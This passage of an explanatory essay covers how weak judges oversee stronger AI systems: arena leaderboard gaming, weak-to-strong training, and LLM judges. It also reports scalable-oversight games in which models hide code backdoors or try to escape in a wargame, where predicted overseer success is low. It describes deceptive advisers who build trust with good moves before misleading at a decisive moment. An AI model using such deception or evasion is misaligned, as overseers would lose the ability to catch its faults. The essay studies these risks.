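In the second row, the judge doesn't favour confident writing, and Bold still comes first. With 10,000 votes from judges like the one in the last row, the 95% interval around Bold's 80-point lead would be only about 7 points either side, but the order would still be wrong.

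The problem gets worse as systems improve. If Careful gets 2% of questions wrong and Bold gets 3% wrong, a perfect judge would put Careful ahead by about 3 points, but the judge in the last row would put Bold ahead by about 71, almost entirely because of style. Superhuman systems would presumably make few errors that their judges could notice, so votes between them could depend mostly on things other than accuracy.

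### Picking the best of many scores

Developers can also raise their arena ratings without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also enters models in the arena, and they acknowledge this.

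They tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. The difference is well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score. Because of this random variation, a developer who submits the same model twice and publishes the higher score will gain about 6 points on average. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the average gain would be about 22 points.

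Real versions aren't identical, so private testing may also find one that voters really prefer. In a second test, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Publishing the higher score is less misleading if people also get that version, but the score will still include some luck.

Training on arena data has a bigger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test with arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena questions are only a sample of what people want from a model, and voters' preferences roughly indicate whether the model provides it.

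Small differences at the top are also fragile. Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes and found that dropping 0.003% of all votes, or one or two in 50,000, could change Chatbot Arena's top model. This happens when the leaders are almost tied, so it's a good reason to treat them as tied, but not to doubt a lead of 200 points. Deliberate fraud can have a larger effect, and a few hundred false votes can move a model up the ranking, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025).

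### Training a strong chess player with a weak teacher

Votes alone don't show how often the voters are wrong. Researchers who study weak judges therefore use tasks with known answers, such as chess puzzles, and hide the answers from the judge.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a weak model stood in for a human teacher. Researchers trained it on correct answers, then used its own answers, mistakes included, to train a stronger model. If the student only copied its teacher, it would end up no better. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the measure of success:

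performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. The students usually did surpass their teachers. On standard language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was very weak. On chess puzzles, the results were decent when student and teacher were close in strength, but with the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

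A falling share doesn't have to mean that larger students play worse, as these invented scores show.

| | Weak teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller student | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Larger student | 40% | 55% | 90% | 30% |

The larger student solves more puzzles, but more of its ability goes unused. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to train superhuman systems with human judgements. The models are from 2023, so the exact percentages are of historical interest. A more lasting limitation is that measuring how much ability goes unused requires the correct answers. Where nobody has them, people could still train a system this way but couldn't tell how much of its ability they had recovered.

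### Chess advice from people who want you to lose

A strong adviser may also mislead on purpose. In one informal game, a weak club player faced a program that was probably too strong for him to beat alone. Three considerably stronger players advised him on his moves. One wanted him to win, and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. He won, but afterwards he was 70% confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

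He could win without knowing whom to trust because the dishonest advisers spent half the game suggesting good moves to earn his confidence, and the program made several mistakes. He also turned down the honest adviser's suggestion of a sacrifice that would have led to a simple winning endgame, because everyone found it suspicious. One game with a modest gap in skill can't show how a novice would fare with advisers of grandmaster strength. Using chess programs as advisers, as some researchers have proposed, would allow a much larger gap and many more games.

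A dishonest adviser could be very effective by giving good advice until the right moment to give bad advice. Keren found that even a simple rule for choosing when to supply one engine move raised a player's average score from 0.51 to 0.66. If timing matters as much for bad advice, the adviser could be right on every move but one and still make the player lose, so a record of mostly good suggestions would be poor evidence of honesty.

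### Ratings for judges and for the systems they judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how a judge's chances of success fall as the system it judges gets stronger. They had many pairs of language models play four games in which one model, the "Guard", tries to catch or see through another, the "Houdini". They gave each model separate Elo ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, then plotted both against the model's general ability.

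They expected each curve to be flat while a model is too weak to play, then to rise in a straight line, and finally to level off when more ability no longer helps. Results from a simple counting game related to Nim roughly fitted this shape, since the strongest models found the optimal strategy and couldn't improve on it. In the four main games, they mostly saw only part of the curve, and the slopes differed. Stronger models were better at judging debates, but hardly better at winning them. When one model hid a fault in a program and another looked for it, ability helped the attacker more than the inspector.

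The table gives predicted success rates when the system is 400 points above the overseer in general ability. The predictions allow for supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Each stage is easier than supervising across the whole gap at once, but every stage has to succeed.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
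|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The prediction for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Although Debate looks much better than the other games, they can't be compared directly with it, because random play almost never wins them.

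These are extrapolations from fitted lines, and the models acted deceptively only because they were instructed to. The scale is also questionable because Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings. Their study of how well judges see through stronger systems therefore relies on the votes of judges whom those systems may have misled. They acknowledge that the ratings are imperfect and may partly reflect how well a model suits people's preferences.

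The type of mistake matters as well as the number. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that most judges erred mainly by accepting wrong answers. The strongest judges rejected fewer than 5% of correct answers when they had a transcript of the discussion. If a developer uses the verdicts as rewards in training, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the system to give more answers like it.

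### Language models as judges

Many developers now use language models as judges because they are much faster and cheaper than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in ordinary chat. That is a good result for predicting people's votes, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge can also agree with people by sharing their bias towards confident answers.

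Language models also tend to favour their own writing. Later research suggests this is partly because they favour familiar text, so they may also favour other models that write similarly. When chess engines judged each other, the judge likewise agreed most often with the player most like itself.

Taking a majority vote among several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, but their unanimous verdicts look more convincing than one model's opinion.

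Mathematics offers a way to test model judges, because experts can mark the same solutions. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), leading language models marked solutions written by people, and no model matched the expert's mark exactly in more than 38% of cases. Human graders using the same marking scheme agreed with each other much more closely. In the disagreements the researchers examined, the models' most common error was giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. The models were far less reliable than a proof checker, though many of their misses may have been small, and developers have since replaced some of them, including GPT-5.2.

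Seeing a system's reasoning can make a weak judge worse. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a weak judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning, mainly wrong ones that it had previously rejected. A stronger judge was much harder to mislead, but in 14% of samples it switched to rejecting a correct answer.

A judge's weaknesses can also pass to the systems that learn from it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines models trained on the verdicts of judges that couldn't see the right answers. Making one judge stricter reduced its student's wrong answers from 31% to 2%. But for every 100 new questions, students trained at the strict setting withheld 20 to 44 correct answers they could have given. Students trained with random rejections withheld about as many when they refused equally often, so most of the loss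 came from how often the judge rejected answers. A developer who looked only at wrong answers would think strictness had greatly improved the student.

### Testing the judge

DeShong and colleagues propose a way to screen judges before any expert is involved. In their example, five language models acted as judges, marking the answers of an AI coach for dental hygiene students on seven measures. The researchers checked for missing or unusable marks, compared the judges with each other, looked for favouritism towards related models and tested whether the choice between two versions of the coach depended on the judge.

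On six of the seven measures, two smaller judges running on local computers agreed with the large commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. No judge met the criterion for favouritism. The checks also showed that some of the coach's answers had been cut off, and that one commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge noticed.

Comparing judges can't show whether the odd one out was seeing errors that weren't there or was the only one to see real errors. DeShong and colleagues say that judges can agree and all be wrong, and that only experts can settle the matter. They had not yet asked any experts, and a language model had written all their training examples. Like consistency checks, comparing judges can give reasons to reject a judge but can't show that one is right.

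The obvious next step is to calibrate the judge to experts' judgments. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for AI answers about the news in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the company Forum AI. They interviewed senior specialists about how they assess such answers and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label examples, and the developers adjusted an automated judge until it reproduced the labels.

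Two experts judging whether answers were neutral had an agreement of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge scored 0.86 against their consensus on a different scale, F1, which combines how many of the judge's positive labels were right with how many positives it missed. Because the scales differ, the two scores can't be compared to tell whether the judge agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other. The calibrated judge did far better than leading uncalibrated models at assessing the quality of sources. The company has an obvious interest in these results, but the method is sensible and probably produces a much better judge than asking a model for its opinion.

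However, calibrating a judge against experts can't reliably make it better than they are. A judge that copies the experts' mistakes will agree with them more often than a perfect judge would, as with engines that mark chess moves. Developers who keep adjusting the judge to increase agreement will therefore train it to make the same mistakes. A Go judge calibrated on the professionals of early 2016 might have marked AlphaGo's move 37 as a mistake, as the commentators first did.

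Goldfarb and colleagues also cite research finding that experts' intuition is reliable in fields with regular patterns, where they have had long practice and feedback on their decisions. Long-range political prediction lacks these conditions, and experts have done poorly at it. An automated judge calibrated on their opinions would also do poorly, even if it agreed with them closely.

### When to follow surprising advice

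One view is that a doctor should follow a system with an excellent record even when it recommends a treatment that seems wrong. Experts' objections to a stronger system are often false alarms, as the Bayes example showed for chess moves, and a doctor who overrules the system whenever it is surprising will lose most of its benefit. Goldfarb and colleagues mention decades of studies in which simple mechanical rules often did better than clinicians' unstructured judgement.

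The opposing view is that nobody should act on surprising advice without a reason they can check. Its supporters can point out that a track record measures average accuracy, and that surprising cases aren't average. An invented record of 1,000 diagnoses, all later confirmed or refuted, shows how much this matters.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 940 | 30 |
| System wrong | 10 | 20 |

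The system was right 97% of the time and the doctor 95%. In the 40 cases where only one of them was right, the system was right in 30, or 75%. If they also gave different answers in the 20 cases where both were wrong, the system was right in only half of their 60 disagreements. When they disagree, the doctor should still usually prefer the system's diagnosis, but with far less than 97% confidence.

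A system may have hardly any track record on very surprising advice. If it has made only four recommendations as strange as the one being judged, and all four were right, the 95% interval for its true success rate on such recommendations extends down to about 40%.

Deferring to a system is reasonable when its record includes many similar disagreements, when events rather than opinions decided who was right, and when the system hasn't changed since. A chess player can follow Stockfish without understanding its moves, because Stockfish meets all three conditions and has beaten strong opponents in many similar positions. A high arena rating is a much weaker reason to follow a model's medical advice, because the rating records what voters liked, not what happened to patients.

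A long record can also stop being relevant without warning, as KataGo's did once people learned the ring attack. A system's record may also be a poor guide when someone could gain by manipulating its information, or when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in the trials. The system's own confidence may not reveal the problem, just as KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning didn't reveal its weakness to the attack.

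But demanding a reason can lead a judge to reject good advice that has no explanation a person can follow, and a persuasive explanation can make a weak judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. Reasons help when the judge can test them. A system that suggests a rare disease as a diagnosis can name a blood test that should come back positive. A system that recommends a strange experiment can predict the result, and researchers can run a small version first. Neither check requires anyone to reconstruct how the system reached its conclusion.

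Both approaches are weakest in policy. Few policy decisions closely resemble each other, their results may take years, and, as with conditional forecasts, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A government can sometimes get the missing evidence by trying the policy in a few randomly chosen towns. If it can't, and the policy would be hard to reverse, it should ask for a reason that people can check, even though it will then reject some correct advice.
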